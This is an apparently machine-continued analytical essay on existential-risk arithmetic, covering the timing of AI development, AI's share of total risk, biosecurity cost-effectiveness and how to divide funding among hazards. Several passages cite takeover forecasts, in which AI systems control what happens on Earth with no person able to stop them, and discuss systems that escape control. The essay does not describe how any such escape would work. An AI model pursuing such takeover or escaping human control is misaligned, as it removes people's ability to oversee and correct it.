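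McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research lowers this by one percentage point. Each year of delay also adds exposure to the state risks in Ord's table, mainly nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, which add up to about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by about 300 times as much as it adds in state risk.

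McAleese concludes that delay is worthwhile unless it adds more than about one percentage point of rival risk a year. The threshold is higher than that when AI is very dangerous. The probability of getting through both the wait and the transition is exp(−bT) × (1 − p), so a further year of delay raises it if

(yearly fall in p) / (1 − p) > b

If p is 50% and falls by one point a year, delay breaks even when the rival hazard is 2% a year. This is double McAleese's figure because AI would have ended half of the worlds that a rival hazard ends during the wait. As p approaches zero, the break-even rate falls to 1%.

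If a ten-year delay lowers AI risk from 50% to 40%, total risk falls from 50% to 40.4% under the running example's rival hazard of 0.073% a year. With a rival hazard of 1% a year, total risk would still fall, to 45.7%, but at 2% a year it would rise slightly, to 50.9%.

The one-point figure is a guess, but the conclusion could hold even if the figure is much too high. If AI risk is now 10%, as in the running example, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers that risk by more than 0.066 percentage points. Delay would therefore still be worthwhile if research progressed at a fifteenth of the rate McAleese supposes.

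A bigger worry is that AI risk might stop falling during a delay, or even rise. The first percentage points of risk may be much easier to remove than the last. McAleese also warns of a hardware overhang, in which computers keep improving during the delay until many small and less careful groups can build superintelligence. A delay with this result could raise both the risk from AI and the risk from other hazards.

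The assumption that aligned AI ends every other hazard may overstate the risk of delay. If AI would only reduce the rival hazard, b in the formula should be only the part of that hazard that AI would remove. If advanced AI made rival hazards worse, for example by helping people engineer pathogens, delay would lower total risk even without progress on alignment.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, takes the Fermi paradox as evidence that the danger lies in hazards that come before AI, since a runaway AI would spread visibly through space. Delaying AI would then be riskier than it seems. One reader replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising anything. Also, if AI risk is 10% and falls by one percentage point a year, the argument would reverse McAleese's conclusion only if it supported a risk from non-AI hazards above 1.1% a year, 15 times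 the rate in the running example.

### Other technologies that arrive in steps

New technologies besides AI may also pose transition risks. McAleese combines Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for unforeseen and other human-made risks into about 8% this century, close to the 10% for AI. He suggests that if this combined risk is higher than the risk from AI, or is increasing, speeding up AI might lower total existential risk.

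The risk added by delaying AI depends on when the other hazard arrives, so comparing the two totals isn't enough to decide whether to delay. An 8% risk spread evenly over the century adds only about 0.08 points a year, but if it comes all at once, even a short delay can add much more. Suppose a new biotechnology has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe on arrival, AI has a 10% chance, and an aligned AI would make the biotechnology safe. Total risk is 10% if AI comes first and 17.2% if the biotechnology does. Bringing AI forward to arrive first removes 7.2 points of risk but adds one point for each year of alignment research lost, so it lowers total risk only if AI has to move by less than about seven years. McAleese prefers to slow down the dangerous technology, which changes the order without giving up research time.

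*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies the effect of speeding up technological progress in general. In its first model, the hazard depends on the overall level of technology, so faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. A stage with a hazard of 1% a year carries an 18% risk if it lasts 20 years, but 9.5% if it lasts 10.

This argument applies differently to transitions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if developing a technology is an experiment with a fixed risk, running it sooner leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged. Even for state risks, their result requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. In one of their examples, accelerating technology without speeding up improvements in protective measures reduces the probability of long-term survival to zero. Alignment research would be such a measure if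 money and faster computers could not shorten the years it needed.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The paper considers only the interests of people alive today, who can expect about 40 more years of life on average, or about 1,400 if aligned superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would therefore raise their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%.

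Bostrom then allows for delay. Each year of waiting, ordinary mortality is 2.5%, but safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining AI risk. The paper's formula gives the delay that maximises life expectancy. If successful AI is assumed to end the rival hazards, almost the same formula gives the delay that maximises humanity's chance of survival, with the running example's rival hazard of 0.073% a year replacing ordinary mortality.

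| Remaining AI risk removed per year | Best for lifespans, AI risk starts at 50% | Best for humanity's survival, AI risk starts at 50% | Best for lifespans, AI risk starts at 10% | Best for humanity's survival, AI risk starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No delay | 132 years | No delay | 52 years |
| 5% | 9 years | 70 years | No delay | 38 years |
| 10% | 9 years | 41 years | No delay | 25 years |
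| 20% | 7 years | 23 years | 1 month | 15 years |

The 132-year figure should not be taken literally, because it assumes that rival hazards stay constant for more than a century. But the delays in the survival columns are far longer because most people who die during a delay die of ordinary causes, and those deaths do not end humanity. The 97% threshold therefore does not show how much existential risk is worth accepting if future generations matter. Bostrom leaves that question aside, and the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that the analysis "might never get done".

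In his more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety work will go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then test the system itself, and that it will slow down within a year or so. A few months of delay at that stage could therefore lower AI risk more than several years of delay beforehand. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the capability and then perhaps pausing before full deployment.

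Speed in the first stage is harder to justify if the aim is to minimise existential risk. Rival hazards pose a risk of only 0.073% a year, so moving quickly avoids little of it and would have to improve safety in some other way. The pause carries its own risk, because nearly general AI might help people make weapons or push countries towards war. If this raised the rival hazard tenfold, a one-year pause would have to lower a 10% AI risk by about 0.66 percentage points to reduce total risk. That seems achievable if testing is as productive as Bostrom expects, but a badly enforced pause might only move the work to secret or military projects.

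### Early and late arrival

When advanced AI arrives also affects its share of the total risk. In the table, AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on arrival, whatever the date, and the hazard from other causes stays at 0.073% a year until then. The figures cover 100 years.

| AI arrives after | AI's figure | Rivals, if AI leaves them unchanged | AI's share | Rivals, if successful AI ends them | AI's share |
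|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10.0% | 6.4% | 61% | 0.4% | 96% |
| 50 years | 9.6% | 6.7% | 59% | 3.6% | 73% |
| 95 years | 9.3% | 7.0% | 57% | 6.7% | 58% |

If AI arrives early, other hazards have less time to cause an existential catastrophe first. This effect alone changes AI's share of the total risk by only four percentage points, because the other hazards are unlikely to cause such a catastrophe even in 95 years. The date matters much more if successful AI removes the other hazards. A forecaster who expects this and learns that AI will arrive in five years rather than 50 should raise AI's share from 73% to 96%, even though the transition is no more dangerous. In practice, early arrival would probably also leave less time for safety research, which would raise the risk from AI as well.

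In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with no person able to stop them (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano thinks many people might well die, but this definition doesn't require extinction.

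*Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Christiano puts the probability of AI takeover at 10% within one year and, if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, nearly 50% within three. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he also gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. Dividing 10% by one third suggests about a 30% chance of takeover if such a system arrives, although the two estimates may rest on different conditions.

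If a forecaster accepts the 50% figure, counts a takeover as an existential catastrophe, and keeps the running example's rival hazard, AI accounts for more than 99% of the risk over the next three years. Over the whole century, its share is 93% if rival hazards continue after the transition. Because AI so often causes a catastrophe early in the century, the probability that a rival hazard causes one first falls from 6.7% in the running example to 3.6%.

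### Three hazard structures for the same forecasts

Estimates for longer periods depend even more on how the hazard changes after AI arrives. In 2026 Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez asked how likely human civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, and compared three models of the hazard:

- a time of perils, meaning a dangerous period that humanity may outlast;
- a competing-risks model in which the world moves between states, each with its own rates;
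- a causal model in which the hazard depends on how AI capability and governance develop.

Sepulveda-Jimenez based the natural background rate on humanity's record of survival and updated the models with the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. The models' median probabilities of collapse ranged from about 0.01 to about 0.49, a spread wider than the uncertainty within any one model. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single long-run figure mostly reflects the modeller's structural assumptions and should not be read as a measurement.

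The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%. If the hazard stays at the same average level for 1,000 years, the total risk over that period is 12%. If it drops after 2100 to the natural rate of at most one in 870,000 a year, the total is about 1.1%. Both assumptions fit the forecast, since it covers only the first 78 years. With the experts' forecast of 6%, the 1,000-year totals are 55% and 6%.

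The forecasts also concern extinction, but the models predict collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez included a parameter to link the two outcomes and found that the data could not determine it, so the result stayed close to the starting assumption.

This is a good reason not to quote a 1,000-year figure without its model. It is weaker evidence against estimates for this century, which the tournament forecasts address directly. The range may also make the choice of model structure look more arbitrary than it is. Sepulveda-Jimenez labels the lowest figure "post-alignment", which suggests it describes a world where alignment has succeeded. If so, part of the range comes from disagreement about what will happen, and evidence about AI could narrow it.

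*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* builds a similar belief into its model. It uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts to estimate the extra danger during the time of perils, and assumes that an economic transformation, most likely through AI, would end that period. A reader who expects AI to make pandemics more common should reject that assumption, even if the model fits the forecasts well.

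AI's share is just as sensitive to such assumptions over long periods. Suppose AI arrives after 50 years with a 10% transition risk. If it ends the other hazards, its share of the total risk is 73% over both 100 and 1,000 years. If the other hazards continue unchanged, its share is 59% over 100 years but only 17% over 1,000, because those hazards have another 900 years to cause an existential catastrophe.

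## Setting priorities: the value of cutting AI risk while other hazards remain

Preventing an AI catastrophe is worth less if something else would probably end humanity soon afterwards. The best-known dispute over how much this reduces the value of prevention is about pandemics, but the same reasoning applies to AI.

### The price of reducing pandemic risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated what it costs to save a year of life by making human extinction from biological weapons less likely. Their formula for the cost per life-year is

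C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a programme, N is the number of extinction-level biological catastrophes expected in a century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the fraction of the risk the programme removes.

The programme would bring health systems everywhere up to international standards, at a cost of about $250 billion for a century of protection. The World Bank expected such standards to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the standards would prevent only 1% of extinctions, because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everyone would try to defeat medical countermeasures. They set L at 10¹⁶ life-years, roughly equal to a population of ten billion surviving for a little over a million years.

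"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" estimates the probability of a biological existential catastrophe in three ways. The first uses a 2008 conference survey, which put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones. The second starts from the risk of accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens, and assumes that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would be existential. The third extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks. Under these estimates, the biosecurity programme evaluated in the paper would cost between 12 cents and $1,600 for each life-year it saved by reducing existential risk. It would cost at least $250,000 for each life-year it saved from smaller biological attacks.

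Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this calculation leaves out background risk, the risk from every other cause. Better hospitals might save humanity from a pandemic, but a nuclear war could still wipe it out a century later. If the total risk is r in every century and humanity survives this one, it can expect to last about 1/r more centuries. At 20% a century, that is five centuries, or 5 × 10¹² life-years, 1/2,000 of the figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie used.

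Thorstad first assumes that the programme lowers biological risk in every future century, then that it does so only in this one. The second assumption is fairer, because the $250 billion pays for only one century of the programme.

| Basis for the biological risk | Original cost per life-year | Total risk 20% a century, protection in every century | Total risk 20%, protection this century | Total risk 1%, protection this century |
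|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.13–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $250–$10,000 | $25–$500 |
| Pathogen research | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $62,500–$3.1 million | $3,100–$156,000 |
| Past wars and attacks | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $36,000–$100,000 | $1,800–$5,000 |

The survey row differs from Thorstad's. He copied the bottom of the survey range as 0.5% instead of 0.05%, and one of his figures for a 1% total risk assumes a biological risk of 2%, which is more than the total.

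Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. If total risk is 20% a century and the biosecurity programme protects only this century, it is never that cost-effective. If total risk is 1%, it is that cost-effective only near the top of the survey range. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's narrower conclusion, that preventing extinction is better value than preventing small attacks, mostly holds after the correction. Only the estimates from pathogen research now overlap with the $250,000 figure.

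### If the danger is temporary

Almost all of the correction comes from assuming that risk stays high for ever. If risk is instead 20% in this century and in each of the next two, then falls close to zero, 64% of the worlds that survive this century also survive the next two and reach the long, safe future. A cost of $5 per life-year then rises to about $8, compared with $10,000 if the risk is permanent.

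A forecaster doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. If there is a 10% chance that risk almost vanishes after this century, the cost is about ten times the original estimate, $50 instead of $5. Even if that chance is only one in 2,000, the safe future adds as many expected life-years as the dangerous one.

In an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agreed that lasting high risk would reduce the benefit of preventing extinction from "overwhelming" to "large", but he considered lasting high risk the more contentious assumption. He gave the example of the nautilus, a shellfish whose family has survived for some 500 million years. If humanity has even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting that long, that chance alone gives it an expected future of more than a million years.

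Thorstad accepts that a lasting fall in risk would restore the case for astronomical value, but doubts that it will happen. The fall would also have to be very large, because even a risk of 1% a century from now on gives an expected future of only 100 centuries. Ord's reply is convincing as arithmetic, since an average over possible futures gives most weight to the longest ones. But the average then depends on a small chance of an enormous future, and Ord suggested that critics might do better to question whether people should choose by such averages.

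Thorstad also mentions in a footnote that N and L are linked, because a riskier world has a shorter future. Multiplying their separate averages can therefore overstate the benefit. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, the pandemic risk is 0.1% a century and the future holds 10¹⁶ life-years. In the other, the risk is 2% and the future holds 5 × 10¹² life-years. Multiplying the average risk by the average future gives about ten times the correct expected loss, because most of the pandemic risk is in the world with little future to lose. Multiplying an average AI risk by an average future could produce the same error.

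The length of the future affects the value of surviving this century in the same way whichever catastrophe humanity avoids. It matters a great deal to someone choosing between AI safety and malaria nets. Someone choosing between AI safety and pandemic prevention can ignore it and compare how much each raises the chance of surviving this century, unless one of them also changes the risk in later centuries.

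### What a small cut is worth

If the hazards are independent, the probability of surviving the century is

S = exp(−(H_AI + H_R))

H_AI is AI's cumulative hazard and H_R is that of all rival hazards. A small reduction of size ε in H_AI raises the probability of survival by about

S × ε

An equal reduction in H_R has the same effect, because the formula depends only on the sum of the two. The timing within the century makes no difference either.

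In the running example S is 83.3%, so reducing either cumulative hazard by 0.01 lowers the total risk by about 0.83 percentage points. The gain is less than one point because a sixth of the worlds saved from one catastrophe go on to suffer another. AI's 60% share of the total doesn't affect this gain, so a funder who can remove 0.01 of hazard from AI or from pandemics for the same money should be indifferent between them.

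AI's share matters if effort removes a fraction of a hazard instead of a fixed amount. Cutting AI's hazard by a fraction f lowers the total risk by about

S × f × H_AI

Cutting AI's hazard of 0.109 by 1% lowers total existential risk by 0.091 percentage points, while cutting the other hazards' combined 0.073 by 1% lowers it by 0.061 points. The first reduction is 1.5 times the second, which is also the ratio of their shares of the total hazard.

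Some projects remove a roughly fixed amount of hazard, and others remove a roughly fixed fraction of it. A law that closes one known route to a dangerous pathogen is of the first kind. If scientists then discover another route, the total risk rises and the law becomes slightly less useful, because a world that it saves is more likely to end in some other way. Alignment research may be closer to the second kind. A technique that works on a tenth of the systems that would otherwise have escaped control prevents more catastrophes if there are more such systems.

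Even for proportional cuts, a higher risk isn't always a stronger reason to act. The value of a 1% cut in AI's hazard rises with that hazard until the cumulative hazard reaches 1 (a 63% net probability), then falls. Ignoring other hazards, the cut raises the probability of survival by 0.37 percentage points at that peak, but by only 0.23 points if AI's net probability is 90%, because when the cut prevents one AI disaster, another usually still occurs.

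When later centuries are also risky, a rise in risk can make reducing it less worthwhile, even at much lower levels of risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that $250 billion would cut biological risk this century by 1%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the same sum would cut this century's AI hazard by 1%. If the future holds 10¹⁶ life-years, the cost per life-year in the running example is about 3 cents. If the 16.7% risk recurs every century, the cost is $46.

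If total risk rises permanently to 25% a century and AI keeps its share, the cost becomes $48. AI risk has grown by half, but reducing it is slightly worse value because humanity's expected future is shorter. The cost falls to $39 if the whole increase comes from AI and rises to $76 if it all comes from other hazards. Thorstad calls this reversal a "dialectical flip", because people who argue for very high risk may be weakening the case for reducing it. Ord had made much the same point in *The Precipice*.

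### The value of removing AI risk after a revision

Removing a hazard completely is too large a change for the approximation. The exact reduction in total risk from removing cause k is

S × (exp(H_k) − 1)

The table applies this to the running example after the total risk for this century rises from 16.7% to 25%. The last column shows the effect of cutting AI's hazard by only a tenth. All figures are percentage-point reductions in total risk and assume that the hazards are independent. If they are not, removing AI risk could reduce the total by much less.

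| How the forecaster revises | Removing AI risk | Removing all rival hazards | Cutting AI's hazard by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 9.6 | 6.3 | 0.92 |
| Proportional rescaling | 14.1 | 9.1 | 1.31 |
| Cause-specific hazards, news about AI | 18.0 | 5.7 | 1.63 |
| Cause-specific hazards, news about rivals | 8.7 | 14.6 | 0.82 |
| AI's subdistribution hazard held fixed | 9.2 | 14.1 | 0.87 |

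Removing AI risk is worth about twice as much in the third row as in the fourth. The order of priorities also changes. If the news was about AI, removing AI risk achieves three times as much as removing all the other hazards, but only three-fifths as much if the news was about the other hazards. A funder who rescales without asking what the news was about would put AI first in both cases.

When estimates of the other hazards rise, the benefit of eliminating AI risk falls from 9.6 to 8.7 percentage points. AI is as dangerous as before, but surviving the other hazards is a tenth less likely, so preventing an AI catastrophe is worth a tenth less. Holding AI's subdistribution hazard fixed instead gives a benefit of 9.2 points, because this method implies a slightly higher AI hazard.

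The method doesn't affect the value of a fixed cut of 0.01 in either cumulative hazard. The cut is worth 0.75 points after each of these revisions, compared with 0.83 before.

### When risks are high

Under the formula for removing a hazard, the benefit of removing the largest risk is disproportionate to its probability. For example, two independent risks with net probabilities of 80% and 20% give a total risk of 84%. Removing the larger one cuts the total by 64 percentage points, to 20%, while removing the smaller one cuts it by 4 points, to 80%. The larger risk is four times as probable, but removing it reduces the total 16 times as much.

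*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) reports that people find it hard to judge the value of cutting one risk while others remain. In an online summary, Elga gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%. The first change reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.81 and the second by 0.69.

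*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* reports experiments in which 2,072 participants divided a fixed budget among several existential risks. Participants responded sensibly to how much the money could reduce each risk, but gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive. Wording that emphasised survival did not correct this. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision makers whole budgets, each labelled with the total risk that would remain, instead of one project at a time.

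The effect is modest at the levels in Ord's table. Elga notes that Ord recognises this in an appendix to *The Precipice*, and calculates that raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth only 10% more for a risk with 90% survival than for one with 99%. In the running example, humanity's separate chances of surviving AI and the rivals are 89.6% and 93.0%, so cutting AI's net probability by a percentage point is worth about 4% more than making the same cut for the rivals. But someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is nearly certain should concentrate on AI much more than its share implies.

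### How one cut raises the value of another

Because survival probabilities multiply, reducing one hazard makes reducing the others more valuable, so the reductions are what economists call complements. In the running example, removing AI risk lowers the total risk by 9.6 percentage points if the other hazards remain, but by 10.4 points if they have already been removed.

The difference is larger when the total is high. Suppose the total risk is 80% and AI accounts for 48 percentage points of it. Removing the AI risk alone lowers the total by 32.5 points, and removing the other hazards alone lowers it by 18.1, but removing both lowers it by all 80 points. More than a third of the benefit therefore comes only if both efforts succeed. A funder who expects pandemic prevention to succeed has more reason to pay for AI safety, although the two compete for the same money.

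People's reactions can strengthen the effect. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) points out that health agencies usually judge a programme against one disease by its effect on that disease alone, and so may underestimate its value. The reason, according to *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* (Dow, Philipson and colleagues, 1997), is that people gain little by avoiding a distant cause of death when a nearer one is likely to kill them first. Once a vaccine removes the nearer threat, they have more reason to guard against the others.

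They tested this on the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization and found evidence of such spillovers, including on causes of death that the vaccines could not affect biologically. The vaccines affected these causes by changing people's behaviour. Assuming that other causes of death stay the same would therefore have understated the vaccines' benefit.

If governments behaved like this, making AI safe would encourage them to protect a future that had become more likely. If they responded by cutting the other hazards by a tenth, the benefit of removing AI risk would rise from 9.6 to 10.3 points. But the comparison with vaccines is loose, because a parent who protects a child from a second disease gets most of the benefit, whereas a government that reduces extinction risk shares it with other countries and later generations. Making AI safe might also make governments complacent about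 other hazards. Unlike the complementarity that comes from multiplying survival probabilities, this second kind depends on how governments behave, and the immunisation results are weak evidence of how they would respond to extinction risk.

### How the 2022 forecasters would have spent the money

The participants in the 2022 tournament had to set priorities as well as estimate risks. In surveys before and after it, the organisers asked them to divide three things among the various hazards:

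- an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risk;
- the time of 100 new researchers who could work in any field;
- $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risk, in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on it.

Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts, despite disagreeing about AI risk, both gave AI the largest allocation in every case but one. The exception was in the later survey, where superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second. In both surveys, both groups gave AI a smaller percentage on the $50 billion question than on any other.

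Hadshar attributes this to participants' belief that AI was underfunded. The first two questions concern additional resources, so a neglected hazard can come first even if it is not the most probable. The $50 billion question removes existing spending, so neglected hazards lose that advantage. This explanation fits the answers of the superforecasters, who considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe.

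The wording of the questions could also explain the different rankings. The $10,000 question refers to existential risk, while the $50 billion question refers to catastrophic risk. The superforecasters considered AI the larger extinction risk, so they could reasonably have put AI first on the existential risk question and nuclear war first on the catastrophic risk question without considering existing budgets. They could have put AI first even with a low absolute forecast, because AI was still the most likely of the listed causes.

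In the $10,000 question, anyone who only wants the greatest expected reduction in risk should put all the money toward the most promising hazard, because such a small sum hardly changes the value of further spending. Someone who splits it may be hedging against uncertainty, or spreading money too evenly, as Elga and colleagues' participants did. We therefore can't infer from the size of each allocation how much more valuable a participant considered AI work.

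### Neglectedness and tractability

Ord proposes in *The Precipice* that the world divide its resources among risks in proportion to their contribution to total risk, if the risks are equally tractable or nobody knows which are more tractable. Tractability is how far a given effort reduces a risk. *A critique of The Precipice* faults Ord for spending much of the book estimating the risks and hardly any estimating their tractability, even though he accepts that tractability is essential for setting priorities.

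Ord's rule follows from a particular assumption about diminishing returns. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* sets out the general condition for the best budget, which is that the last dollar does equal good wherever it goes. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one risk to another would help. Now assume that each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of any hazard. The effect of the next dollar on cause k is then proportional to

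H_k / x_k

H_k is the cumulative hazard from cause k before any spending, and x_k is the amount already spent on that cause. The ratios H_k/x_k are equal when spending is proportional to hazard, as Ord recommends. The factor S affects every cause equally and cancels, so the best division of spending depends on each cause's share of the hazard, not on the total.

The same formula measures neglectedness. Suppose AI accounts for 60% of the hazard but receives 20% of the money. The next dollar then does six times as much good on AI as on other hazards. If news about other hazards raises the total risk estimate to 25%, AI's share of the hazard falls to 38%, and the next dollar does about two and a half times as much good on AI. If news about AI causes the same rise, the next dollar does about 12 times as much good on AI. In all three cases the next dollar should go to AI, because its share of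 the hazard exceeds its share of the money.

Changes in funding can therefore change priorities even when risk estimates stay the same. When the MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field, the field lost about 45% of its funding. Under this assumption, that made the next dollar spent there about 80% more valuable, as an 80% rise in the nuclear hazard would have done.

Other patterns of diminishing returns give different budgets. Suppose each $10 billion spent on a hazard halves it. With $100 billion to spend, the best plan gives AI $53 billion in the running example and $58 billion after the news about AI. The news raises AI's share of the hazard from 60% to 75%, but its share of the budget by only five points. With $10 billion in total, the same news raises AI's allocation from $8 billion to the whole budget.

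Equal tractability is also a strong assumption. If a dollar cuts every hazard by the same proportion, AI is the better target in the running example. The rival hazards become the better target only if a dollar removes more than 1.5 times as large a fraction of them as of AI risk. That threshold rises to 2.9 after the news about AI and falls to 0.6 after the news about rivals, so it changes by a factor of nearly five depending on which the news is taken to be about. Assumptions about tractability can differ by more than that. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that the same health programme would be 20 times as effective, proportionally, against ordinary pandemics as against extinction.

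There is some evidence on what mitigation could do about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the 272 experts whom MIT surveyed, reports how much they expected practical, cost-effective measures to lower the chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030:

| AI risk | Business as usual | With practical measures | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% | 45% |
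| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | 59% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 47% |

Three of the four fractions are nearly the same, which is roughly what a forecaster would expect if effort reduced each risk in proportion to its size. The paper gives two less encouraging explanations: measures against these risks may already be under way, and larger risks can fall further. Respondents did not say what the measures would cost, and a catastrophic outcome in this survey need not be existential. The results support treating AI risk as reducible, but they don't show that a dollar does more against AI risk than against pandemics.

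News that changes the estimate of a risk can also change the estimate of its tractability. Suppose a forecaster nearly doubles AI's hazard because a promising line of alignment research has failed. Each dollar spent on the remaining research may now remove a smaller fraction of the hazard. If that fraction falls by half, the dollar does slightly less good than before. If AI's hazard had instead risen by the same amount because companies were ignoring safety methods that already work, persuading them to adopt those methods could be a better use of money than before.
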